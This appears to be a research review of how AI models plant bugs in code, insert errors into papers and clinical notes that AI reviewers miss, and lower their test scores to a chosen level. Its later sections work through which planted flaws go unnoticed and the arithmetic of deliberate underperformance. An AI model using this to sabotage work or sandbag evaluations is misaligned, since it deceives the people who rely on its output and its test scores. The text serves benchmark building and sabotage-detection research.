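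4. Train on real fixes run backwards. A bug fix turns broken code into working code, so the reverse of a fix is an example of how to break working code. A model can learn from thousands of these.

SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues' collection from the first section, uses the first two methods, along with mechanical edits and attempts to undo past changes to a project.

Only the first method directly tests whether a model can plant a flaw on request. The bugs in rewrites and new features are accidental, because the model is trying to write correct code. The training method produces deliberate bugs, but the model has been trained on thousands of examples, so its success rate is a poor guide to how well prompting alone would work.

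The four methods differ widely in how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they use per bug. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them on the same files. Asking for a bug took 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, a model trained on reversed fixes took about 17,000, and rewriting took 35,000 to 63,000. Adding new features took 2.29 million, because the model has to explore a whole project, think of a feature and build it, and the finished feature may not introduce a bug.

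The feature method also depends on the model making mistakes. *BugPilot*, which introduced it, concedes that it may stop yielding bugs as models improve. Asking for a deliberate bug doesn't have this problem, and a model that programs better should, if anything, be better at planting one.

### Deliberate and accidental bugs

In *BugPilot*, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 128 Python projects, with tools for viewing and editing files and running commands. It was asked to add a bug in some runs and a new feature in others. Three models then tried to repair the resulting code. For comparison, they also tried to repair bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing changes that human programmers had committed to real projects.

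| Repairing model | Undone human changes (R2E-Gym) | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 repaired the accidental bugs less often than the deliberate ones, by 13 and 14 percentage points. GPT-4o, which is much weaker at programming, repaired the accidental ones more often. This may be because the deliberate bugs required a skill that GPT-4o lacked, such as tracking how data changes as a program runs, whereas a few of the accidental ones had simple fixes.

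*BugPilot* presents the accidental bugs as more natural and therefore more realistic, but they also came from much larger sets of edits. These patches averaged 4,376 tokens, compared with 435 for the deliberate bugs. About half of the lines were documentation, but counting only code, the accidental patches still averaged 207 lines and the deliberate ones 15.

The prompts explain much of the difference in edit size. The request for a feature required a complex edit with related changes in at least two files, while the request for a bug allowed changes to several files but didn't require them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of intent.

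The deliberate and accidental bugs were also filtered differently. The model could run the tests before handing in its work. A failing test meant success when it was planting a bug but was something to fix when it was adding a feature, so the accidental bugs that remained were mostly ones that Claude Sonnet 4 had overlooked or failed to fix. This filter would favour hard bugs even if accidental bugs were no harder in general. Claude Sonnet 4's own blind spots can't fully explain the gap, though, because it was as large for GPT-5. The pipeline description also says that the model keeps changing the code if the tests still pass. If that applied to the feature runs, some of the accidental bugs would have been partly deliberate.

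Other evidence suggests that the size of the required change affects how often models succeed. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, compared eight public coding benchmarks and found that the size and spread of the required change accounted for about three quarters of the variation in average success rates. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, and some of them ask for whole programs instead of repairs. Other factors clearly matter too, since the deliberate bugs in *BugPilot* came from shorter patches than the SWE-smith bugs (435 tokens against 598), yet all three models repaired fewer of them.

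Chen and colleagues provide something close to a replication. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fast Chinese model, produce both deliberate and accidental bugs from the same set of files, then gave the bugs to four models to repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 80% of the deliberate bugs and 59% of the accidental ones. For the other three models, the differences were 4 percentage points or less, and two of them did slightly better on the accidental bugs. So only the model that had made the bugs did much worse on the accidental ones. This isn't strong evidence, because the sample of accidental bugs was probably tiny. The reported repair rates of 58.62%, 37.93% and 62.07% match 17, 11 and 18 repairs out of 29.

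The gap in *BugPilot* is real for those bugs and those two models, but there is little reason to think intent caused it. A fairer test would compare deliberate and accidental bugs of the same size in the same files, but none of these studies did.

*BugPilot* also criticises the deliberate bugs for their lack of variety. Most involved either faulty record-keeping or two parts of a program changing the same piece of data. But the prompt suggested five kinds of bug, and nearly all were variations on these two. The model did roughly what the prompt asked, so the lack of variety reflects the prompt more than the model's range.

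### Running real fixes backwards

Chen and colleagues started with more than 134,000 reports of real bugs and their fixes. They filtered these down to 13,407 fixes from 688 projects and, for each one, computed the edit that turns the fixed file back into the broken one. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, to produce this edit from the fixed file alone, so it had to learn where to put a bug as well as how to write it.

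In a second variant, the small model writes a plan in ordinary language instead of code. The plan covers which part of the file to change, what that part does now, how to alter it and what will go wrong. A second model then carries out the plan as a routine editing job, with no hint that the result will be a bug. Chen and colleagues hid the purpose so that the second model would follow the plan instead of relying on its own knowledge of bugs.

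The target files came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real repair tasks, and the training data excluded every project in that set. Each method had up to five tries per target. A bug counted as usable if it made a previously passing test fail and human reviewers judged it non-trivial, which ruled out tricks such as replacing a function with an empty placeholder.

The variant with the plan produced a usable bug for 94.0% of targets, compared with 72.6% for the variant in which the small model wrote the code itself and 72.2% for the best rewriting baseline. Training on reversed fixes alone therefore worked little better than prompting. The large improvement appeared only when a second model did the editing. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the training, because Chen and colleagues did not test the second model with plans from an untrained model.

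The retries did little for the small model working alone. Its first try used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, and the other four used a temperature of 1, which makes it much more random. On a sample of 50 targets, 69.0% of attempts at temperature 0 were usable, and 23.4% at temperature 1. If the five tries were independent, they would succeed on about 89% of targets:

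1 − (1 − 0.690) × (1 − 0.234)⁴ ≈ 0.89

The actual yield was 72.6%, barely above the rate for a single try. Unlike GPT-4o mini in the hardware designs, this model had to use the same file for every try, and if it failed on a file once, it usually failed again.

The training improved variety more than success rate. At a moderate temperature, about 47% of the small trained model's attempts were usable, compared with 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the prompt simply asked for a bug. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the small model's usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% of DeepSeek's. Training could therefore help a lot when a requester needs fifty bugs per file, but may add almost nothing when they need only one. The small difference in success rates is also relevant to whether models fail when prompted because they lack the ability, which a later section discusses.

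### Why planted bugs can be harder to repair than real ones

Chen and colleagues found that artificial bugs were harder to repair than real ones, though one would expect the opposite. The table shows how often four models repaired bugs from each source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the bugs in the three rows that start with "Prompt".

| Source of the bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
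|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| Prompt for a bug | 80% | 36% | 58% | 64% |
| Prompt for a rewrite | 68% | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Prompt for a feature | 59% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Reversed fixes, small model alone | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| Reversed fixes, with a plan | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

The result from Chen and colleagues may not mean that models now plant better-hidden bugs than people make by accident. There are at least two less impressive explanations, which they did not test.

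One possible explanation is that the models remember the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified consists of public issues with public fixes, and models may have seen both in training. Remembering the particular fixes could explain the gap, but knowing the projects in general can't, because the planted bugs are in the same projects and files. Chen and colleagues also tested the four models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that experts wrote from scratch and whose solutions never entered the public projects. The models solved between 24% and 63% of them, a far smaller share than on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the explanation, but the DeepSWE tasks are also much longer, so the models would probably have done worse on them anyway.

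The other explanation is that the descriptions were unclear. SWE-bench Verified contains only issues that human engineers judged solvable from the information given. For a planted bug, a language model writes the description from the edit, a failing test and the test's output, and the pipeline includes no human check of its quality. Some descriptions are poor. One in *BugPilot* says that examples in the documentation of Pydantic, a library for checking data, fail when run. It then provides code that "should work fine normally" and speculates about the cause. A model may fail to repair this bug because the description doesn't make clear what is wrong.

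The figures in *BugPilot* partly test this explanation. R2E-Gym combines real changes by human programmers with descriptions written by a language model. Using the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 63.5% of these bugs and 66.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 and GPT-4o did about 3 percentage points better on R2E-Gym than on SWE-bench Verified. So machine-written descriptions do not always make a bug harder to repair. They might still do so for planted bugs, which have no real user's complaint or programmer's purpose behind them.

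The planted bugs may also be somewhat harder in themselves. Those from the reversed fixes changed about 19 lines on average, compared with 14 for the real issues. Comparisons among the planted bugs are the safest, since their descriptions come from the same kind of process. Of these bugs, the ones made with a plan had the lowest resolve rate for all four repairing models, roughly half that of the bugs DeepSeek produced on request. This is decent evidence that practice on real fixes leads to harder bugs. The gap between planted and real bugs is much less informative, at least until someone has people check the descriptions and repeats the test.

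### More bugs or better-hidden bugs

Planting more bugs also makes repair harder. Wu and colleagues did this with machine learning projects, where a bug often causes no error and only makes the trained system less accurate. Their main benchmark uses 22 projects, each built for a past data-science competition with its own scoring rule.

A model called the injector explores a project and adds bugs wherever they seem to fit, with a quota of files and lines to change. Automatic checks then run the altered project. The attempt passes if the project crashes or its score gets worse by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. Where nobody has measured that variation, the score has to get worse by at least 10%. If the attempt fails, the injector receives feedback and can try again, up to five times.

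This check can't show whether every change works. If the injector makes 20 changes and the score collapses, one change may have done all the damage. Wu and colleagues therefore added an ablation, a procedure that removes or isolates parts to see which ones matter. It first undoes the changes, starting with those most likely to matter, until the original score returns. It then applies each change alone to the clean project and measures the effect.

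Of the 364 changes in the first version of the benchmark, 267 (73%) affected the final score. The other 97 had no effect or one too small to count. Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these from the versions with up to ten bugs per project. In a separate set with about 50 bugs per project, 1,042 of 1,068 changes (97.6%) had an effect, counting crashes. These figures could be slightly off because testing each change in isolation misses those that do harm only in combination. Ordinary software tests miss them too, and the studies that rely on such tests generally don't look for changes that do nothing. Part of a large planted bug may therefore have no effect.

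The benchmark has four tiers, with 1, 5, 10 and about 50 bugs per project. A repair counts only if the score recovers, the program still uses the parts that the injector altered, and a judge model confirms that every bug is gone. The best repair rate falls from 95% of projects at 1 bug to 32% at both 5 and 10 bugs and 9% at about 50.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the bugs in the last tier are better hidden. If a model fixes each bug with probability q, independently of the others, it fixes all n bugs in a project with probability qⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 show how much of the decline this explains:

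| Bugs per project | Individual bugs fixed | Full repairs expected from qⁿ | Actual full repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 28% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 18% | 31.8% |
| About 50 | 86.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5.5 fixed nearly as large a share of the bugs in the last tier as in the first, but the number of projects it fully repaired fell from 20 of 22 to none. The typical bug was hardly any harder for this model, so the decline comes almost entirely from having more bugs to fix in each project. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best score in both tiers, fixed 95.5% of the bugs in the first tier but only 54.9% in the last, where the projects were also about twice as long. It still fully repaired two of the 22 projects in the last tier.

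Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about hidden bugs by comparing "visible" and "silent" ones. The model repairing a project can see a validation score, which the program calculates on data reserved for checking. The final score comes from test data that the model never sees. A visible bug lowers the validation score, whereas a silent one lowers only the final score. One silent bug shifted the program's labels by one position, which left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the final score to 0.017. Every model in this comparison fixed silent bugs less often than visible ones.

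A single silent bug can be enough to mislead a model that is looking for it. In a project for detecting insults in online comments, the injector added random noise to the final predictions. Qwen3.5-9B, without any special training, found a gap of 0.005 between its validation score and the expected one and treated it as the bug. It spent 43 turns adjusting other settings and never opened the file with the noise. These bugs are subtle specifically to a model that can run the program but has access only to the validation score. Someone who wants hard bugs should probably consider what the model can observe before adding more of them.

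### Do planted bugs look like real ones?

Chen and colleagues had three software engineers compare planted bugs with real ones from the same project. The engineers saw each bug's description and edit, then voted for the one they would be more likely to come across at work. They chose the planted bug in 61.2% of cases for the variant with a plan, 55.9% for the small model alone and 51.8% for the best rewriting baseline. They chose bugs that a model had produced on request substantially less often.

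A perfect imitation would score 50% on this test, so a score of 61.2% doesn't mean that the planted bugs were more realistic than real ones. The engineers may have preferred bugs that seemed typical, while real bugs are often peculiar. The language model's tidier descriptions may also have raised the score.

Qi and colleagues report a better result for requested bugs. They paired 700 bugs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted in Java projects with 700 historical bugs of similar size from the same projects. Two other models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then picked the more realistic edit in each pair without knowing where either came from. They chose the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, which is close to chance. To check that the judges could spot artificial edits, Qi and colleagues added conspicuous clutter, such as pointless helper functions, to 100 of the planted bugs. The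 judges then picked the historical bug 92% and 84.5% of the time.

The result is encouraging, but the judges were models and were not very consistent. When Qi and colleagues swapped the order of the two edits, the two judges chose the same edit again only 68% and 64% of the time. This noise pushes any score towards 50%. The bugs had also been through the disguising step, and matching them by size removed one clue that might have given them away. An experienced engineer who knows the project could well do better than the two models.

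In the machine learning projects, a practitioner judged 27 of 30 planted bugs plausible. But a model that rated all 364 original changes for realism gave 21 the lowest score, for what Wu and colleagues call overt sabotage. In the published examples of such bugs, the injector had invented a fact about the data and added a comment citing it to justify the damage. A reader who trusts comments might accept this, but checking the data would immediately raise suspicion.

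The realistic bugs were also harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs with the two highest realism ratings, compared with 27% to 28% of the others. The nine other models in the comparison showed the same pattern. Many of the realistic bugs were choices a competent engineer could have made, such as training on too small a share of the examples, and reading the code gives little reason to question them. This suggests that asking for ordinary bad decisions instead of elaborate traps produces bugs that a repairing model is more likely to miss.

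## Can a model write errors into expert documents that readers miss?

Models can write real errors into research papers, and other models miss some of them. When graduate-level researchers checked 58 errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted in machine learning papers, they accepted 57 as genuine. In three 2026 studies, the best AI reviewer missed 19% to 29% of the planted errors. None of these studies tested what human reviewers would miss in the altered papers.

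### Judging an error without a test

A bug in a program can make a test fail, but a false sentence in a paper triggers no such failure. Someone has to judge whether the altered passage is wrong and, if so, whether the error matters.

Suppose a paper reports a trial, in 400 randomly chosen classes, of the gradebook program from the first section. If a model changes 400 to 40 in one place, the paper contradicts itself, so the error is real, but most readers would take it for a typo. If the model instead writes throughout that the teachers chose the classes themselves, the conclusion becomes much weaker. But the paper then consistently describes a worse study, and it is debatable whether it contains an error at all.

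Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, ran into both problems. They had GPT-5.4 plant errors in papers from a large AI conference to test a system that reviews papers automatically. Two people checked a sample of 35 errors and agreed that 22 (63%) were valid and that 9 were too minor to note.

### One error for every claim

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tried to make errors matter by aiming each one at something the paper claims. They took 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each work through all of them:

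1. The model reads the paper and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrites one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports it.
3. A fresh copy of the same model checks that the new text introduces an error, and doesn't just announce one or point out a weakness that the paper already had.
4. A fresh copy reads the change and an explanation of it, and predicts how often a model reviewing the paper would find the error. The pipeline keeps the error only if the answer is less than about 20% of the time.
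5. A fresh copy receives the altered paper, learns that somebody has tried to break a claim, and names up to ten suspicious passages. If one of them matches the planted error, the pipeline discards the error.
6. A program turns the altered paper into a PDF.

Step 5 is self-detection, in which a fresh copy of the model that planted a flaw tries to find it. The table shows what was left after each stage.

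| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Left after the validity check (step 3) | 9,105 (99%) | 4,008 (99%) |
| Left after the ease filters (steps 4 and 5) | 632 (7%) | 1,560 (39%) |
| Left after making the PDF (step 6) | 468 (5%) | 1,287 (32%) |
| Papers with at least one error left | 265 (43%) | 448 (72%) |

The last row is the pipeline yield. The models didn't cause all of the losses, since missing files stopped some papers from compiling. Before compilation, 55% of the papers had a usable error from GPT-5 and 84% had one from Gemini.

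GPT-5 lost 93% of its errors but still reached 55% because it wrote about 15 per paper, while Gemini wrote between 6 and 7. If every error had the same independent chance of survival, about 65% of papers would have kept at least one of GPT-5's errors and 96% at least one of Gemini's. The actual yields were lower, probably because some papers are harder to corrupt than others, as with the repeated tries in the first section. Differences in the number of claims per paper would also lower the yields.

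One of Gemini's errors shows what the pipeline produces. The original paper studies reviewers who collude to get assigned to each other's submissions. Conferences often let reviewers bid for papers, and the authors simulated an assignment based on this score:

score = ½ × T × 2^b

T measures how well the paper's text matches the reviewer's expertise, and b is 1 if the reviewer bid for the paper and 0 otherwise. A bid therefore doubles the score. Gemini changed the formula to

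score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

With T at 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid used to raise the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but now raises it only to 0.36. The paper still reports that undetected colluders got up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which is hard to believe if bids have so little effect.

The new formula is plausible in itself, and a conference could well use it, but the method no longer matches the results. A reader would have to rerun the simulation to be sure of the error. When asked to find serious errors in this paper, Gemini named four passages but missed the formula. Grok 4, a model from xAI, named seven, and the formula was sixth on its list.

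In early trials, the models sometimes drifted towards superficial or stylistic mistakes, so Xi and colleagues changed the prompt to require a core conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. The prompt also says that a master's student who has not read the paper in depth should not easily notice the error. The models occasionally refused to write false scientific content (a later section covers refusals). Xi and colleagues discarded those cases, and each model still produced at least one error for every paper.

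### Are the errors real?

The validity check in step 3 rejected fewer than 1% of the errors, which could mean that the errors were good or that the check was lax. To find out, Xi and colleagues had graduate-level machine learning researchers examine 29 papers for which both models had a surviving error. Two researchers judged each paper independently. They accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT-5's, rejecting one that nobody could have identified from the paper alone.

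This result is better than it may seem. A model can't find an error that isn't there, so a harmless change is very likely to pass the ease filters in steps 4 and 5. If the models had written many harmless changes, those changes should have appeared in this sample.

Only one of the 58 errors was invalid, but the sample is small enough that the true share could be as high as about 9%. The researchers also judged only whether each error was real, not whether they would have noticed it.

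The most likely reason for the gap between this result and the 63% from Biswas and colleagues is that an error written to break a claim is rarely too minor to mention. The two groups of checkers may also have applied different standards. Weaker models can't explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 is newer than both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Does GPT-5 plant weaker errors?

Each model checked its own planted errors and discarded the ones it found, so the survival rates of 7% for GPT-5 and 39% for Gemini depend on how well each model finds errors as well as how well it plants them. GPT-5's rate may be low because it is good at finding errors, not because its errors are much weaker than Gemini's.

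The final test in *FLAWS* helps separate the two skills. Xi and colleagues took one surviving error per paper and asked five models to find serious errors in the PDFs, without telling them about the planted one. Each model could name up to ten passages. The table shows how many each model named on average and how often one of those passages matched the planted error.

| Model looking for errors | Passages named | Gemini's errors found | GPT-5's errors found |
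|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 23.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 is clearly better than Gemini at finding planted errors. A filter had already removed every error that a copy of GPT-5 could find on its first attempt, but GPT-5 still found 30.9% of the rest in the final test. Gemini, which was seeing GPT-5's errors for the first time, found only 13.6%. GPT-5 also names more than twice as many passages as Gemini, which gives it more chances to include the right one.

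All five models found fewer of GPT-5's surviving errors than of Gemini's. The difference was 7 to 11 percentage points for the three models that planted none of the errors, which give the fairest comparisons. So GPT-5's surviving errors were harder to find, although the survival rates suggest the opposite.

This still doesn't show that GPT-5 writes harder errors. Xi and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them: GPT-5's errors may be harder, or Gemini's filter may have let more easy ones through. The second explanation must be at least partly right, given how much better GPT-5 is at finding errors.

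A rough calculation suggests that stricter filtering may not explain everything. Suppose GPT-5 had also filtered Gemini's errors. It found 44% of the ones that Gemini had left, and removing those would leave about 22% of the original 4,025:

0.39 × (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.22

That is still three times GPT-5's 7%, so GPT-5 may catch its own errors more easily than Gemini's. But the calculation probably understates how strict the filter is. In step 5 GPT-5 knew that somebody had tried to break a claim, and step 4 had already removed errors that merely looked easy. GPT-5 also tried to break more than twice as many claims per paper, and some of those may have been hard to break convincingly. Settling the question would require testing the same third model on both models' unfiltered errors.

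So the 7% is best read as a success rate against a very demanding reader, a copy of GPT-5 that was warned in advance and given ten guesses. A human reviewer gets no such warning. A later section discusses what a model's failure to fool its own copy implies about its self-knowledge.

The detection rates in the table can also include chance matches. Xi and colleagues count an error as found if a model quotes a matching passage, whatever problem the model reports there. The matching passages include the altered text and other parts of the paper that the change affects, such as the sentences reporting the 30% result in the collusion example. A model that objected to this result for an unrelated reason would get credit, and a model that quotes more passages is more likely to get credit this way. Running the same models on the unaltered papers would show how often this happens.

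The filter is also less thorough than Xi and colleagues expect. GPT-5 found nearly a third of the remaining errors on a second look, whereas they expect repeating the filter to remove only a few more. The second look used a looser rule for what counts as a match, which explains some of the difference.

### Fooling a non-expert

The specialists whom Recchia and colleagues recruited for *FindTheFlaws* were much harder to satisfy than the researchers in *FLAWS*, and accepted only one in six of GPT-4's drafts of flawed science answers unchanged. The main reason is probably that they had a different task. The researchers judged whether an error was real, whereas the specialists judged whether an answer would deceive a non-expert, and improved it if they could. The drafts also came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was much weaker than GPT-5.

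The specialists, most of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, also sometimes found it hard to deceive a non-expert. Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options for 19 questions, usually because the specialists couldn't otherwise construct an adequate argument for a wrong answer. Some wrong answers are apparently impossible to defend convincingly, so a model that fails to defend one may not have been able to succeed.

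Recchia and colleagues tested how hard the finished flaws were to find by giving the flawed solutions and answers to eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best model correctly described the first error in 87% of the flawed solutions to mathematics, science and finance problems. For the flawed science answers, most of which the specialists had revised, the figure was 69%.

Part of this difference comes from disagreement about which error comes first. For comparison, Recchia and colleagues showed o3 each flawed solution alongside the correct one. Even then, its description of the first error matched the official one in only about 90% of the first group and 79% of the science answers. The best model scored about 3 points below these ceilings in the first group and 9 points below in the science answers. This fits the idea that the specialists made the flaws harder to find,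 although the questions also differ.

Neither set has results from human readers. The specialists thought the science answers would fool a non-expert, but nobody in the study tested this.

### Small errors and hidden errors

An error can escape notice because it is well hidden or because it is too small to care about. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) asked models for errors of three grades, so their study can show how these two reasons get confused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted 180 in 15 machine learning papers. Each altered copy of a paper contained about four errors, one each in its citations, numbers, mathematics and general content.

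| Type of error | Mildest grade | Middle grade | Most severe grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Slightly misquoted value | Method credited to the wrong source | Cited conclusion reversed |
| Numbers | Second decimal differs between abstract and body | Two digits swapped | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | Wrong operator | Units that make no sense |
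| General content | Typing mistake | Methods don't match results | Abstract contradicts the body |

Twelve reviewing systems then read the papers. Nearly all found more errors as the severity increased, so the models had largely succeeded in varying how severe their errors were. The strongest systems still found between 57% and 73% of the mildest errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues call the mildest grade of error "subtle", but they are grading the error's size, not whether a particular reader would miss it. A reviewer who notices a typing mistake may not bother to report it, and a wrong sign on a minor term may change nothing important. Someone who asks a model for an error that is hard to find could easily get a trivial one. Xi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a claim.

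The evidence that these errors are real is also weaker than in *FLAWS*. A program checked each edit before accepting it, but people checked only one paper, and only to see whether the reviewers had detected the errors.

### The same errors, different readers

A set of planted errors has no fixed difficulty, because detection rates depend heavily on the reader and its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers as a journal referee would, and it found 11.9% of the errors. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, it found 37.3% of the same errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% with the short request and 53.3% with the long instructions, while GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models and calculation tools, did best on these papers, at 70.6%. On the machine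 learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions did best, at 81.1%.

Changing how a model reads can have as much effect as changing its instructions. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) injected errors into papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one pass. It found 71.6% when a program called OpenAIReview had it read the paper passage by passage and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. Detection improved especially for faulty reasoning, from 36.8% to 68.4%. Flawed arguments often depend on something several pages earlier, and the summary keeps that information available.

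Different models also miss different errors. Combining the findings of six models raised the detection rate in this study to 83.3%. Even if a requester tests a planted error on one model and that model misses it, another may catch it.

Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper, so a human reviewer might well miss a planted error. But the errors a model misses are a poor guide to the ones a person would miss. Biswas and colleagues surveyed reviewers and other committee members at a conference where every fully reviewed paper had received an AI review. About 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and about 47% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty finding.

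### Errors that the reader can't check

Some of the most effective planted errors contradict nothing in the document. For example, to spot a misquoted result, a reviewer has to know the cited paper or look it up. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of these errors in the astrophysics papers. No other system found more than 26.7%. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could access the cited papers online but never downloaded any.

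In the machine learning papers, the advantage of looking things up disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found 57.8% of the citation errors with the long instructions, compared with 53.3% for Skepthical. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Models also seem to know the machine learning literature better. The same kind of error can therefore be easier to find in one field than in another.

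Errors made by leaving something out are even harder to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error. The models found the first batch straight away, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a calculation step that the paper's analysis required, and another removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was computed.

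The best of the 11 systems, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors in the final version, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was the deletion of a statement that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they used. Without that statement, a careful reader should wonder whether they tried many analyses and published only the flattering ones, but no system raised this concern.

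Such a deletion isn't clearly an error. Many honest papers lack a statement of this kind, and a reviewer who doesn't mention its absence has not accepted anything false. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, so some of the seven may have been missed because there was little to find. Litvak's measure also ignores false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify inserted errors were justified. A reader can overlook a real error in a list that long.

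### Proofs and clinical notes

Errors are easier to confirm in formal proofs than in prose. Mathematicians write these proofs in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so it can confirm that a corrupted proof fails. But a missing bracket also makes a proof fail. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 rather than simple rules to corrupt proofs, on the grounds that making a meaningful mistake requires understanding the proof. The intended readers were reward models, which score the work of other models during training.

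In one method, Claude compared correct and incorrect proofs from theorem-proving models and sorted the mistakes into types, such as applying a tactic wrongly or choosing the wrong hypothesis. It then wrote proofs containing mistakes of these types. Another method was to request long proofs that look sophisticated but are wrong, to test whether a reward model gives higher scores for length and technique. Lean can confirm the error, and the reward model's score shows whether it, as the reader, missed the error, so these requests cover the second and fourth of the five conditions separately.

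Clinical notes have no such checker, and a note with a wrong diagnosis can read as smoothly as a correct one. Test collections therefore often pair each note containing an error with a correct note about the same case. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), a model reads each note separately and decides whether it contains an error. Comparing its two answers shows whether it can tell the notes apart, since a model that flags everything would give the same answer for both.

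Errors made for a study may be easier to spot than ones that doctors have selected. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge scored 0.939 on false statements constructed for the study, but only 0.827 on those in *MEDEC* (2024), an older collection of physician-curated errors. Doctors did better than the models of the time in the original *MEDEC* tests, so how hard an error is for an AI judge to spot may again be weak evidence of how hard it is for a clinician.

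By one automatic count in the same study, real AI-written notes also lacked more of the facts they should have contained, an average of 2.0 compared with 1.1 in the test notes with planted omissions. The judge caught more omissions in the real notes than in the test notes, but it also raised many more false alarms. A threshold that works well on planted omissions may therefore be wrong for hospital use.

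## Can a model underperform by a chosen amount?

Models can lower their scores on request, but a prompt alone rarely gets them to the requested score. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 answered 98% of multiple-choice test questions correctly when told to work at 60% of its ability, and 22% when told to work at 40%.

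Unlike a planted bug or an answer that reflects a misconception, a target score is a rate over many items. Any single answer, right or wrong, is compatible with a score of 60%, so to hit that target the model has to coordinate answers it usually gives one at a time.

Studies of requests to underperform report three results that are easy to confuse: the model's average score falls, it falls to the requested level, or the model makes errors only on the questions the request specified and answers the rest as well as before. A model can achieve one of these results without the others.

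### The arithmetic of a target score

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of 200 four-option questions right, and a researcher asks it for 60%. It has to go from 180 correct answers to 120, so it must miss 60 of the 180 questions it would otherwise get right, or one in three. If a is the model's normal accuracy and t is the target, the share to miss on purpose is

f = 1 − t/a = 1 − 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.33

The model can't predict which 20 questions it would get wrong anyway, so it has to deliberately give wrong answers to about a third of all 200.

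It could also guess at random on some questions and answer the others normally. A guess among k options is right 1/k of the time, so guessing removes fewer correct answers and the model has to do it more often:

g = (a − t)/(a − 1/k) = (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.25) ≈ 0.46

That is 92 of the 200 questions. Guessing on every question still gives about 25%, so the model can't expect to reach a target of 20% this way.

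The harder part is deciding which questions to miss. If each question arrives in a separate conversation, the model can't tell how many it has missed so far. It needs either memory across questions to keep a tally or a rule it can apply consistently. It could miss every geometry question, for example, but this produces the target score only if geometry makes up the right share of the test, and the model can't tell that from a single question.

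Another rule is to roll a die for each question and answer wrongly on a 1 or a 2. This works for any test but gives only approximately the chosen score. With 180 questions that the model could get right, the number it misses would typically vary by about 6 in either direction, and the final score would fall between 54% and 66% about 95% of the time.

### Models are bad at rolling dice

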